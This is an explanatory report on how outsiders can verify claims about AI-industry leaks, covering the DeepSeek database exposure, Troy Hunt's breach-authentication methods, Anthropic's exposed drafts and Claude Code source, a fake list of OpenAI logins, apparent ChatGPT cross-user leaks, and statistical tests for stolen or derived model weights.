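Outsiders can sometimes check a researcher's claim without the lab's help. On 29 January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet with no password. According to Wiz, the database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. Wiz then published its findings with partly obscured screenshots.

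While the database was open, anyone who knew the address could have seen that it answered without a password. Wiz's finding was that the database was open, so it needed no stolen account or trace left behind to prove it. Several services continually scan the internet and record which machines respond. Even after DeepSeek closed the database, outsiders could use such a record to confirm that one had been open at that address on a given day.

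Those records would confirm the exposure, but not the contents. For the chats and the keys, readers depend on Wiz's screenshots and description, and Wiz had good reason to look at only a little of what was there. Its figure of a million lines covers all the logs, and many log lines record only that a program started or a request arrived. So the number of people whose chats were readable could be far smaller than a million.

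The ease of checking also makes the incident more worrying, because anyone scanning for open databases could have found DeepSeek's, whereas Hacktron and Cathedral each needed a flaw that few others were likely to know about. Wiz could prove that it had got in, but not that it was the first to do so. Only DeepSeek's own access records, if it kept any, could show who else had been there.

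## Leaked files, user data and passwords

Readers of Wiz's report had no access to DeepSeek's logs, but leaked material sometimes circulates, and anyone with a copy can examine it. They first have to authenticate it, which means showing that it is genuine and comes from where its seller or publisher says it does.

Troy Hunt, an Australian security researcher, runs Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their email address appears in known leaks. He checks each data set before adding it, because he could otherwise accuse a company of a breach that never happened. He has described these checks in detail.

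### How to check that leaked material is genuine

The most reliable check is to compare the leaked file with an original, which is quick to do using hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the whole file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. A match with a hash the company published before the leak is close to proof that the leaked file is genuine, but a match with one the leaker published shows only that nobody has changed the file since.

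A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages automatically, so a reporter can sometimes verify a leaked email years later without the company's help. But drafts, spreadsheets and chat messages rarely carry signatures, and a leaked customer database has no public original to compare it with.

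Comparison with older leaks can expose a fake. In *You Can't Trust Hackers, and Other Data Breach Verification Tales*, Hunt describes a seller who claimed to have data on more than 12 million customers of JB Hi-Fi, an Australian electronics retailer. Hunt usually finds that 40 to 80 per cent of the email addresses in a new breach have leaked before. Every address in this seller's sample had appeared in the 2023 breach of Dymocks, a bookseller, which showed that the sample listed real customers of Dymocks rather than JB Hi-Fi.

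If there is nothing to compare the data with, the next check is for details that an outsider could not know. Hunt's *Here's how I verify data breaches* contrasts two sets of data, each supposedly from a dating site. The first, attributed to Zoosk, had 57 million rows containing only an email address and a password, which could have come from anywhere. The second, attributed to Fling, had internal account numbers, the times people joined and last logged in, and a header naming the database. A forger can make up account numbers, but the company would quickly see that they did not match its records.

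Hunt also looks for patterns that don't fit the supposed source. The Zoosk data had twice as many Hotmail addresses as Gmail, which he thought unnatural. About 88,000 addresses contained "badoo", the name of another dating site, and only 6,400 contained "zoosk".

He then checks a sample of the records with the people named in them. He emails about 30 of his subscribers who appear in the data and sends a small part of their record to those who agree to help. Some people might say yes to anything, so he sometimes asks them to supply a detail themselves. *If I Can Verify Data Breaches, so Can Those Who Are Breached* (Hunt, 2016) describes a Filipino voter who gave him part of a passport number, which matched the leaked electoral roll. Everyone who answered him about Fling confirmed their data, but some people in the Zoosk data denied ever having been members or having used the password beside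 their name.

The data's owner can verify a leak much better than an outsider can, because it can check every record against its own system. Fling's owner confirmed the sample, and Zoosk found that none of the full records it received matched one of its users. Hunt thinks a company that needs more than three hours for this check is doing something wrong. That is fair for a company's own database, but it seems too strict when a supplier holds the data, as Mixpanel did for OpenAI. An owner may also refuse to answer. The Philippine election commission would neither confirm nor deny its leak for weeks, even after intruders had defaced its website.

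Hunt never tries the leaked passwords. Doing so would invade people's privacy and might break the law, and he says his other checks are enough.

### What a genuine file leaves open

Material can pass these checks and still be partly false. In August 2026 a criminal group published data from Carhartt, an American clothing company. Hunt counted 24.9 million email addresses in it, and another site had already reported a similar number. *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the supposed customers were spread evenly over every birth year from 1924 to 1992, and that about as many came from Lesotho as from the United States. Someone had stored millions of computer-generated test records alongside the real ones. The final count was 12.9 million, a figure also given in TechRadar's *Carhartt data breach exposed information from 12.9 million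 user accounts*. Hunt thinks the intruders probably copied everything without noticing the test records, so the data could be authentic in that it came from Carhartt, even though almost half the people in it did not exist.

Deliberate changes are harder to find. Suppose a forger alters 1 per cent of the records in a genuine database. A random sample of 30 records has about a 26 per cent chance of including an altered one. If the forger changes a single email among thousands, a sample will almost certainly miss it, and the genuine emails around it will make it more believable. Comparing the file's hash with that of the original would reveal the change. The owner could also identify it, but may prefer to let people doubt the whole collection.

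A genuine file doesn't show whether the leak is complete. The person who leaked it may have kept the most valuable part to sell, or left out files that would have made the rest look innocent. The file also doesn't show how that person got it. The same file could have come from an intruder, an employee, a careless supplier or a misconfigured server.

Sometimes the source of leaked data remains uncertain. For data attributed to Badoo, some of the people Hunt asked confirmed both their details and their membership, while others recognised their details but insisted they had never joined. Badoo denied that the data was its own. Hunt added the data with the label "unverified", as he explains in *Introducing unverified breaches to Have I been pwned*. *Introducing "fabricated" data breaches to Have I been pwned* reports that he later introduced the label "fabricated" for 24 million rows supposedly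 from Justdate.com, after about a dozen people had replied and none remembered signing up. These labels are more useful than a choice between "real" and "fake", because a leak can contain accurate personal data without reliably showing which company lost it.

### Anthropic's unpublished files

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could retrieve them. The files included a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos, the model that a private group used without permission the following month.

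Roy Paz of LayerX Security, a computer security company, and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had separately located documents. Fortune, where Nolan works, also asked Pauwels to assess the material. The draft's location was much better evidence that it was real than its web page structure, with headings and a publication date, which anyone could have imitated. The files were in the system that held the content of Anthropic's own website, so a forger would have had to get a fake into that system first.

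Anthropic then removed most of the remaining doubt. It closed the store to the public after Fortune told it about the problem, acknowledged that the files were early drafts, and confirmed that it was testing a new model it considered "a step change". It also confirmed the retreat for European chief executives described in one of the files. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April followed the plan in the draft.

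The draft could still contain false claims. In it, Anthropic called the model "far ahead" of any other AI model in cyber capabilities, while the spokesperson who confirmed the model's existence spoke only of "meaningful advances" in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. A draft is good evidence of what somebody at the company was considering saying, but this one was a product announcement, and its comparison with rival models needed test results to support it.

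There is strong evidence that a mistake, not an intrusion, exposed the files. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Anyone who knew how to request unpublished files could get them without logging in. Anthropic attributed the problem to "human error" in configuring the system. The researchers could see for themselves that no login was required, so this part of the explanation does not depend on Anthropic's word.

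Even with a harmless cause, someone hostile could have found the files. As with DeepSeek's database, only the access logs could show who else found them, and Anthropic has not made those logs public.

Many of the 3,000 files were unused images, banners and logos, so far fewer contained secrets. Anthropic said the material did not involve customer data, its core infrastructure or its AI systems. The statement about customer data is easier to believe than most such denials because Pauwels and others who had the files could have contradicted it. The statement about AI systems is true only in a narrow sense, because the files described an unreleased model but did not give anyone a way to use it.

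### The source code of Claude Code

Five days later, Anthropic made a different mistake. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou found on 31 March that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, contained the tool's source code. Anthropic had published that version on npm, a public library from which developers download software.

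This leak was unusually easy to authenticate. Anyone who had downloaded version 2.1.88 could find the file in it independently, without relying on Shou. The npm library lists a hash for each package, which lets developers confirm that they have the package Anthropic published. They could also compare the leaked code with the program customers were already running, so a forger would have had to write about 500,000 lines of code that behaved like that program.

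Reports differ on where the leaked code was stored. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes a debugging file that contained about 513,000 lines in 1,906 files. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the debugging file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage that held the code. The difference affects the hash check, because a package's hash covers only what is inside the package. Either way, the code came from a place that Anthropic controlled.

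Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a release had included "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials. Thousands of people soon had copies and could search them for passwords and keys, so someone would probably have exposed a false denial quickly.

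The company also sent copyright notices to GitHub, where people had posted copies. Under American law, the sender of such a notice has to identify the work and state under penalty of perjury that it is acting for the owner, so a notice is an even firmer acknowledgement than a press statement. But it is poor evidence about any particular copy. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (projects stored on its site), and at least one of them, belonging to a developer called Theo, contained none of the leaked code, so the figure is not a count of copies.

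Help Net Security reported that attackers were offering "unlocked" versions of Claude Code that contained malware, and researchers at the security company Zscaler found one in a repository titled "Leaked Claude Code". Such a copy might contain a lot of genuine code along with code that Anthropic never wrote. A claim that the leaked code contains a hidden feature therefore deserves little trust until the person making it has compared their copy with the original package.

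Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nobody had to break in, but this report still counts it as a security incident because the lapse made internal code public and competitors could study it.

The code was for a harness, the software that gives a model instructions and lets it use tools. It showed how Anthropic makes Claude useful for programming, but it did not include the weights of any Claude model.

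Paz thought someone had bypassed Anthropic's normal release safeguards, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had. The leaked code can't settle this because it doesn't show who approved the release, but Anthropic's release records could. Anthropic's account is not obviously more flattering than Paz's, since it implies that the normal safeguards let half a million lines of code through. Nolan also reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, which makes a weakness in the process more plausible than a single accident would.

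### Twenty million OpenAI logins

On 6 February 2025 someone using the name "emirking" offered more than 20 million OpenAI logins on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data. The next day Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) suggested that, if the claim was true, the seller might have broken into auth0.openai.com, the address that handled OpenAI's logins. The company thought that tricking users one by one was unlikely to yield so many. The forum was offline when Malwarebytes wrote its article, and the company said it had been unable to verify anything.

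Three days later, the security company KELA offered a better explanation, that infostealers had collected the logins. Infostealers are malicious programs that infect people's own computers and copy the passwords saved in their browsers, along with the address of the page each password belongs to. Criminals sell these records in huge collections, and KELA keeps a database of more than a billion of them. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) reports that all 30 logins in the seller's sample were already in that database.

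The matching records came from 14 different sources and involved at least five kinds of malware, with infections between October 2023 and July 2024. This variety suggests that somebody assembled the list from other people's collections, and it would be unlikely in a single theft from OpenAI. Theft by malware also explains why every record mentioned OpenAI's login address, which the users' browsers had saved with the passwords.

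A random sample of 30 can be informative even about 20 million logins. If 10 per cent of the logins had come from somewhere other than infostealers, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 4 per cent of the time. So if the sample was random, it is good evidence that at least nine-tenths came from infostealers, though as many as 2 million could still have come from elsewhere.

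The seller chose the sample, however, so it wasn't random. This probably strengthens the case that OpenAI wasn't breached, because a seller who had broken into OpenAI would have wanted to show buyers something new, such as internal account numbers, rather than passwords that other criminals were already sharing. KELA concluded only that "the majority" of the logins were unrelated to a breach of OpenAI. Its headline is stronger than that, but the analysis cannot rule out a breach.

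KELA sells a service that monitors for stolen logins, so it benefits from warning about infostealers. But other security companies collect the same criminal data and could have exposed an invented match. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "not seen any evidence" connecting the offer to a compromise of its systems "to date". Coming a few days after the offer, that is a fairly weak denial on its own, but together with KELA's matches, it makes a breach of OpenAI an unlikely source for the list.

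The figure of 20 million remains unproven. KELA collected more than 3 million stolen logins for OpenAI accounts in 2024, so a list in the millions is quite possible without a breach. But 20 million is more than six times KELA's total, and nobody appears to have checked the full list for duplicates, old passwords or invented entries.

### Why a working password does not show its source

If a buyer had tried ten of the logins and all ten had worked, that would show that the passwords were real and current. It wouldn't help identify their source, because a password works the same whether malware copied it from a laptop or an intruder took it from OpenAI.

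The user may also have typed the password into a fake login page, or used it on another site that was later breached. Criminals collect old logins into lists and try them on unrelated services, a practice called credential stuffing. Some passwords are easy to guess. "Chatgpt999" was in the seller's sample, and KELA found it in 11 stolen logins with ten different email addresses.

People are especially likely to blame large services for such lists. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* describes a collection of 1.96 billion addresses, of which 394 million, or about 20 per cent, were Gmail addresses. Headlines about an earlier collection from the same researcher had wrongly announced a Gmail breach. Gmail addresses are common in the data because many people use Gmail, and ChatGPT accounts are common in lists of passwords stolen from browsers for the same reason.

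The form in which passwords leak can be more informative than whether they work. Well-run companies store only a hash of each password, which is enough to check a login but hard to reverse if the password is strong. A list of readable passwords therefore suggests that someone took them from the users rather than from the company. This is only a hint, because thieves can work out weak passwords from their hashes, and an intruder inside a login system might record passwords as people type them.

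A password that someone has used on only one site narrows down where the data could have come from much further. Hunt was confident that a set of Dropbox data was genuine partly because it contained hashes of his and his wife's passwords, which were long, random and generated by a program. Nobody could have guessed them, and malware on the couple's computers would have copied the passwords themselves, not Dropbox's hashes. No comparable evidence has emerged for the OpenAI list.

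If a user's login is on sale, a stranger may be able to read their conversations, whether the login came from a breach of OpenAI or from malware on the user's laptop. Changing the password is normally enough after a breach at the company, but malware that is still on the laptop can copy the new password too.

### When a chatbot appears to repeat someone else's conversation

A leaked database at least contains records that somebody stored, but when a chatbot produces what looks like a stranger's medical file, it may have invented it. Language models produce fluent, specific text whether or not it describes anything real. The text may also be real without having leaked from another user, because models sometimes repeat passages from the public web pages used to train them.

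A researcher who publishes as requilence (2025) mistook text made up by a model for leaked text. On 29 May 2025, requilence privately told OpenAI about a fault in a speech-to-text model. When a recording was close to the 1,500-second limit, the model sometimes returned unrelated text in various languages. The passages looked like replies to other people's questions. One was a detailed financial report, in Cyrillic, on an obscure company in Kazakhstan.

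To test whether this was a leak, requilence asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search turned off. ChatGPT replied that it had no financial statements for the company. The researcher took this as proof that the report came from another user, who must have had web search turned on.

The test could not prove that no model had invented the figures, because a model can make up figures without having the real ones. When asked directly, ChatGPT said it lacked the data. A different model, generating text without being asked a question, might make up a whole balance sheet. The test showed only that ChatGPT would not readily supply the figures from memory.

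After almost seven weeks with only an automatic reply, requilence published a warning on 15 July without technical details. OpenAI answered the next morning that it had already fixed the fault, which had cut recordings over a certain limit to nothing and so sent the model an empty request. According to OpenAI, the model then picked a random first fragment of text and continued from there, one fragment at a time.

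Then requilence ran a better test and looked at the numbers. Most were round, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and those the researcher checked did not match the company's public filings or press reports. The researcher withdrew the claim and apologised.

The chatbot very likely invented the report, because OpenAI's explanation also accounts for the changes of language and subject. However, false figures don't rule out a leak, since another user's conversation may also contain figures that a chatbot made up. OpenAI could have ruled out a leak more firmly by searching its stored conversations for the report, but the reply that requilence reproduces doesn't mention such a search.

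*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how Adam Uzonyi received what looked like another person's health records while using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. He reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty, but a reviewer closed the report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed further reports, and OpenAI later reopened the case, saying that a wider review had validated an underlying technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, gave it the top priority rating and paid $2,000.

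Uzonyi writes in his summary that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic and belonged to another user. Later in the same document, he writes that OpenAI did not confirm this, or that the output contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation. The more cautious wording is the safer guide to what OpenAI accepted because it appears with the record of the company's replies.

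The rating is still some evidence of a real leak, because OpenAI would have had little reason to give its top priority to a fault that merely made ChatGPT invent a patient. But OpenAI might have rated the fault highly because it could have mixed up users' data, even if the company couldn't establish that this had happened to Uzonyi. He suggests that a leak could have come from a mix-up in the temporary memory that speeds up replies, or from a search that reached another customer's uploaded files. He did not test either explanation, and OpenAI has not published the cause.

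Uzonyi argues that a lab should compare such output with its own records before dismissing a report. He is right, because failing to reproduce a leak is weak evidence against it. If the fault depends on two people using the system at the same moment, a reviewer who repeats the request alone will probably see nothing unusual. He also thinks it would be unusual for a model to invent detailed, consistent personal data, but the Kazakh report is a good reason to doubt that. Detailed output can justify searching the records, but the search is still needed to establish whether the data is real.

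His conclusion that nobody outside OpenAI could have told whether the data was real is a little too pessimistic. If the output contained enough to find the patient, a researcher could have used Hunt's method of asking the people named. But that would mean using a stranger's medical details to contact them, and many researchers would reasonably refuse.

If a fault can be repeated, a researcher can test for it more safely, without using anyone's private data, by opening two accounts, entering a random string in one and checking whether it appears in the other. There are about 95 million billion possible strings of 12 lower-case letters, so if the exact string appears in the second account, chance is not a plausible explanation. If it doesn't appear, that is much weaker evidence that the fault is absent, especially when the fault is as rare as the one Uzonyi reported.

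Usually only the lab can determine whether a single unexpected reply contains leaked data. OpenAI could search the files and conversations it held at the time for the passage that Uzonyi received. A match would confirm the leak and might identify the patient, who could then be told. OpenAI has not published the result of any such search.

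## Whether a theft of model weights can be proved from outside

Stolen or leaked model weights are easiest to identify when someone posts them online. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the files, run the model and compare it with others. If a thief keeps the weights private, outsiders have far less to test. The two best-known leaks of weights, from 2023 and 2024, were public postings, and neither appears to have involved a break-in at the company that made the model.

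### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but in early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Approved researchers already had official copies of Meta's model, so they could check the leaked one directly. The Verge reported that month that one researcher, Matthew Di Ferrante, had compared the two and found that they matched. A developer known as shawwn, who gave the site an interview on 6 March, said their own copy had come from Meta. Meta would not tell The Verge whether the leak was genuine, though it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. The comparison made Meta's confirmation almost unnecessary, but it could not show which of the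 approved researchers had passed the model on.

The second leak was harder to identify. According to The Decoder, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face in January 2024, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. Nobody outside the company that made it had an official copy to compare it with, so users ran benchmark tests. Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, in most of them, and in one test only GPT-4 scored higher. VentureBeat reported that some users guessed Mistral had leaked a new model on purpose, while others suspected an employee or a customer.

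Few companies at the time could have built a model that scored so highly, but the scores could not show which one had. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, identified the model as Mistral's on 31 January. In a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The leaked model was an old one that Mistral had built from Llama 2, a later Meta model whose weights anyone could download. The copy was quantised, meaning its numbers had been rounded to save space, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that its maker can recognise. Mensch's Hugging Face profile, *Arthur Mensch*, also lists a discussion titled "Might consider attribution" that he opened on the leaked model's page.

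Mistral's confirmation is believable because the company had little to gain from claiming a leaked model that was not its own. It called the model "old", which was reassuring and may be accurate, but the users' tests suggest that the model was still close to the best Mistral had.

### Matching hashes and altered copies

Matching hashes would have proved that a leaked copy of LLaMA was identical to the original, and many people had an original to compare it with. With a closed model, only the lab and perhaps its suppliers have the original weights. A lab could fix this by publishing a hash of each model's weights on the day it releases the model. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights, and anyone who later found a leaked file could check it without asking the lab.

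However, a hash cannot identify an altered copy. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that any change to the weights breaks the match. Quantising miqu would have changed most of its weights, so its hash would not have matched the hash of Mistral's original, even though miqu was derived from it. To find out whether one model descends from another, a tester has to measure how similar their weights are and decide how much similarity is too much to be a coincidence.

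### The test with reshuffled copies

A model starts out as random numbers, which training adjusts. If two models start from different random numbers, the number at a given position in one will have no particular relation to the number at that position in the other, even if both were trained on the same text. But a model made by further training a copy will still resemble the original position by position.

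*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained from separate sets of random starting weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that they were. A model distilled from another model's answers still counts as separate if its developer started from fresh random weights.

Zhu and colleagues make reshuffled copies of the original model to decide how much similarity is suspicious. A layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each doing a small calculation and passing on the result. If someone swaps two units in a layer and moves all their connections with them, the model still gives exactly the same answers. The order of the units depends on the random numbers used to start training, and ordinary training methods treat every position alike, so the same training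 was equally likely to produce any of the reshuffled copies.

If a suspect model is unrelated to the original, it should resemble the original no more than it resembles copies of the original whose units have been reshuffled. An altered copy will resemble the original more closely, because each of its units still looks like the original's unit in the same position, and reshuffling breaks that match.

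The test has four steps:

1. Give the suspect and the original a similarity score, for example from the distance between their weights.
2. Make T copies of the original with the units in random order, and score each copy against the suspect.
3. Count the reshuffled copies that score at least as high as the original did.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that number) ÷ (T + 1).

The result is a p-value, the chance that the original would rank at least this high if the two models were separate. The ranking contains the original and T other versions, and under this null hypothesis the original is equally likely to land in any of the T + 1 places.

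Zhu and colleagues used 99 reshuffled copies (T = 99) for this test. If 59 of them score at least as high as the original, p is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.60, and there is no reason to suspect copying. If none do, p is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. This is the lowest value possible with 99 copies, however far the original outscores them. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 copies, and scoring each one means going through billions of weights.

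They therefore also used a test that needs no reshuffling. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so two unrelated models with ten units each would pair up in exactly the same order about once in 3.6 million tries. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each layer of this type, and the test combines results from all the layers, so the p-values for related models can be extremely small.

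| Model compared with Llama 2 (7B) | Related to it? | p from 99 reshuffles | p from pairing units by their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (7B) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | under 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design and detected all 69 related pairs. These included pairs with Llemma, even though it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text) after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2.

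The other 141 pairs were unrelated, so any match among them would be a false alarm. A tester who treated any p-value up to 0.05 as proof of copying would expect to wrongly flag about seven of them, or one or two with a cutoff of 0.01. A p-value of 0.01 is therefore fairly good evidence against a single suspect that someone had other reasons to test, but poor evidence if the tester found the suspect by going through hundreds of models. The pairing test doesn't have this problem, because no plausible number of suspects would produce a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ by chance.

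Two very similar models might also look related when they are not. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data but from different random numbers, and compared them at four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many results.

The tests also support part of Mensch's account of miqu. When Zhu and colleagues compared miqu with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they got a p-value under 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models with the same design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. This is extremely strong statistical evidence that miqu came from Llama 2, as Mensch had said. But anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and trained it further, so the result doesn't show that Mistral did. For that, the public still has to rely on Mensch's word and on a watermark that Mistral knows how to read.

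The exact p-values require two models with the same design and an ordinary training history. For models with different designs, Zhu and colleagues offer another version of the test, which doesn't guarantee exact p-values. Its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values should be, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in a smaller model. None of the tests shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Two companies in a dispute would need dated training records to settle that. A match also can't show whether an intruder, an employee or a customer took the copy.

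### Newer tests and false matches

Comparing weights now requires much less downloading. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. In tests on public models whose makers had documented their origins, it identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It also worked on a quantised copy of a Mistral model, the kind of copy that miqu was. On a scale where 1 means the same direction in every sampled weight, that copy scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

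The tool raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, which is encouraging, but a tool with a true error rate of 2.8 per cent would have the same result about 5 per cent of the time. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million collections of model files. If someone searched all of them for copies of one model, even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 2,900 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, and their tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with" descent from another model. That wording is right for a statistical result, but headline writers would probably drop it.

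In July 2025, an anonymous group compared a pattern in the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is high, but people argued over the figure for days before anyone showed it beside that range. The analysis then disappeared from its public page, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun it. A dispute about a closed model would be even harder to settle, because only one side would have its weights.

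Thakur and Khoury tested another way of comparing weights, which correctly sorted ten public models into three that descended from Llama 2 and seven that did not. Under their method, a suspect model counts as related only if it scores higher than every unrelated model in the comparison. The strength of the result therefore depends on how many unrelated models the tester has, much as the reshuffling test depends on T. With seven unrelated models, the p-value can be no lower than 1 ÷ 8, or 0.125.

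The smaller experiments are more useful for disputes between labs. The method separated altered copies of a model from distilled models that had learned to imitate its answers, and it made no mistakes in the 45 comparisons between small language models. Someone with both sets of weights can therefore distinguish copying from imitation, at least with models of that size.

### When the thief keeps the weights private

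If a thief uses stolen weights only on their own machines, outsiders have nothing to examine. But outsiders can ask the model questions and compare its answers with the original's if the thief offers it as a service, perhaps modified and renamed.

General similarity between two models' answers is a poor guide to whether one model was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues measured how much pairs of models differed in predicting the next token. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet the two differed more than the first LLaMA and Amber did, which were trained separately.

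More careful comparisons of outputs do better. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a trial of a 2025 method that applies a statistical test to models' answers to many questions. The method identified 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At those rates, an investigator who tested 100,000 models, ten of them copies, would find about nine of the copies and wrongly flag about 42 other models, so most of the accusations would be false. The method would be much more reliable for checking one model already suspected for another reason.

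Other results are weaker. With *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by the tokens they favour, a related pair would score higher than an unrelated pair about 86 per cent of the time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing methods because they don't guarantee a limit on false matches. It proposes reporting a set of possible ancestors that includes the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. This seems a sensible way to report uncertain evidence, but a company accused of theft could argue that its model came from another ancestor in the set.

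Even a reliable match between outputs has explanations other than stolen weights. The suspect's developer may have distilled the original, which makes the answers similar by design. The two developers may also have trained on the same data. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text, so a model can pick up another model's habits, and even its name, even if its developer never queried that model. In the trial reported in *Witness Overlap*, the unrelated pairs came from different model families, so the single false alarm doesn't show how the method would perform on a distilled model.

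A planted secret would be better evidence. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a developer trains a model on a secret random string. If a suspect model can complete the string given only its beginning, it very probably contains the original's weights, because a model distilled from ordinary answers would not have seen the string. To convince outsiders, the lab would have to show that it chose the string before the dispute began, which it could do by publishing the string's hash in advance.

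Someone claiming to have the weights could also prove it to the lab without posting them. The lab could pick 20 positions at random and ask for the number stored at each. Even with a one-in-ten chance of guessing each number, a person would guess all 20 correctly only once in 10²⁰ tries. Correct answers would prove that the person either had a copy or could still read the original. This test depends on the thief wanting recognition or money, and the public would again have to trust the lab's report of the result.

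### Accusations against Chinese developers

Nearly all the public accusations that Chinese companies have taken American models are about distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence.

Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026. It attributed more than 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges it counted to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 (about 1 per cent) to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other firms. These are the right kinds of evidence, but Anthropic did not release enough for an outsider to repeat the identification.

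DeepSeek answered part of OpenAI's accusation during peer review of its paper on the R1 model at the journal Nature. Nature reported in September 2025 that the company's researchers had told the reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had learned from web pages, which include text written by other AI models. This reply is more useful than a general denial because it is specific, but it covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, not other kinds of answers or other companies' models. Outsiders could test the claim against DeepSeek's full training data, but DeepSeek has not published it.

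The longest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the joint advisory from September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For each company, the agencies list American models and the skills the company supposedly took from them. They assert this without providing records of the requests.

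Readers can still check the agencies' dates, and some conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and given the wrong end date. That would be a small mistake and wouldn't show that the distillation never happened, but it is a good reason not to treat the lists as if they were copied directly from the logs.

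The list for Moonshot AI also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly. Anyone may download the model and collect its answers without an OpenAI account. This suggests that the agencies listed models Moonshot had used, whether or not the use broke any rules.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China responded to the accusations by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. This response did not rebut the accusations, and it is consistent with their being either true or false.

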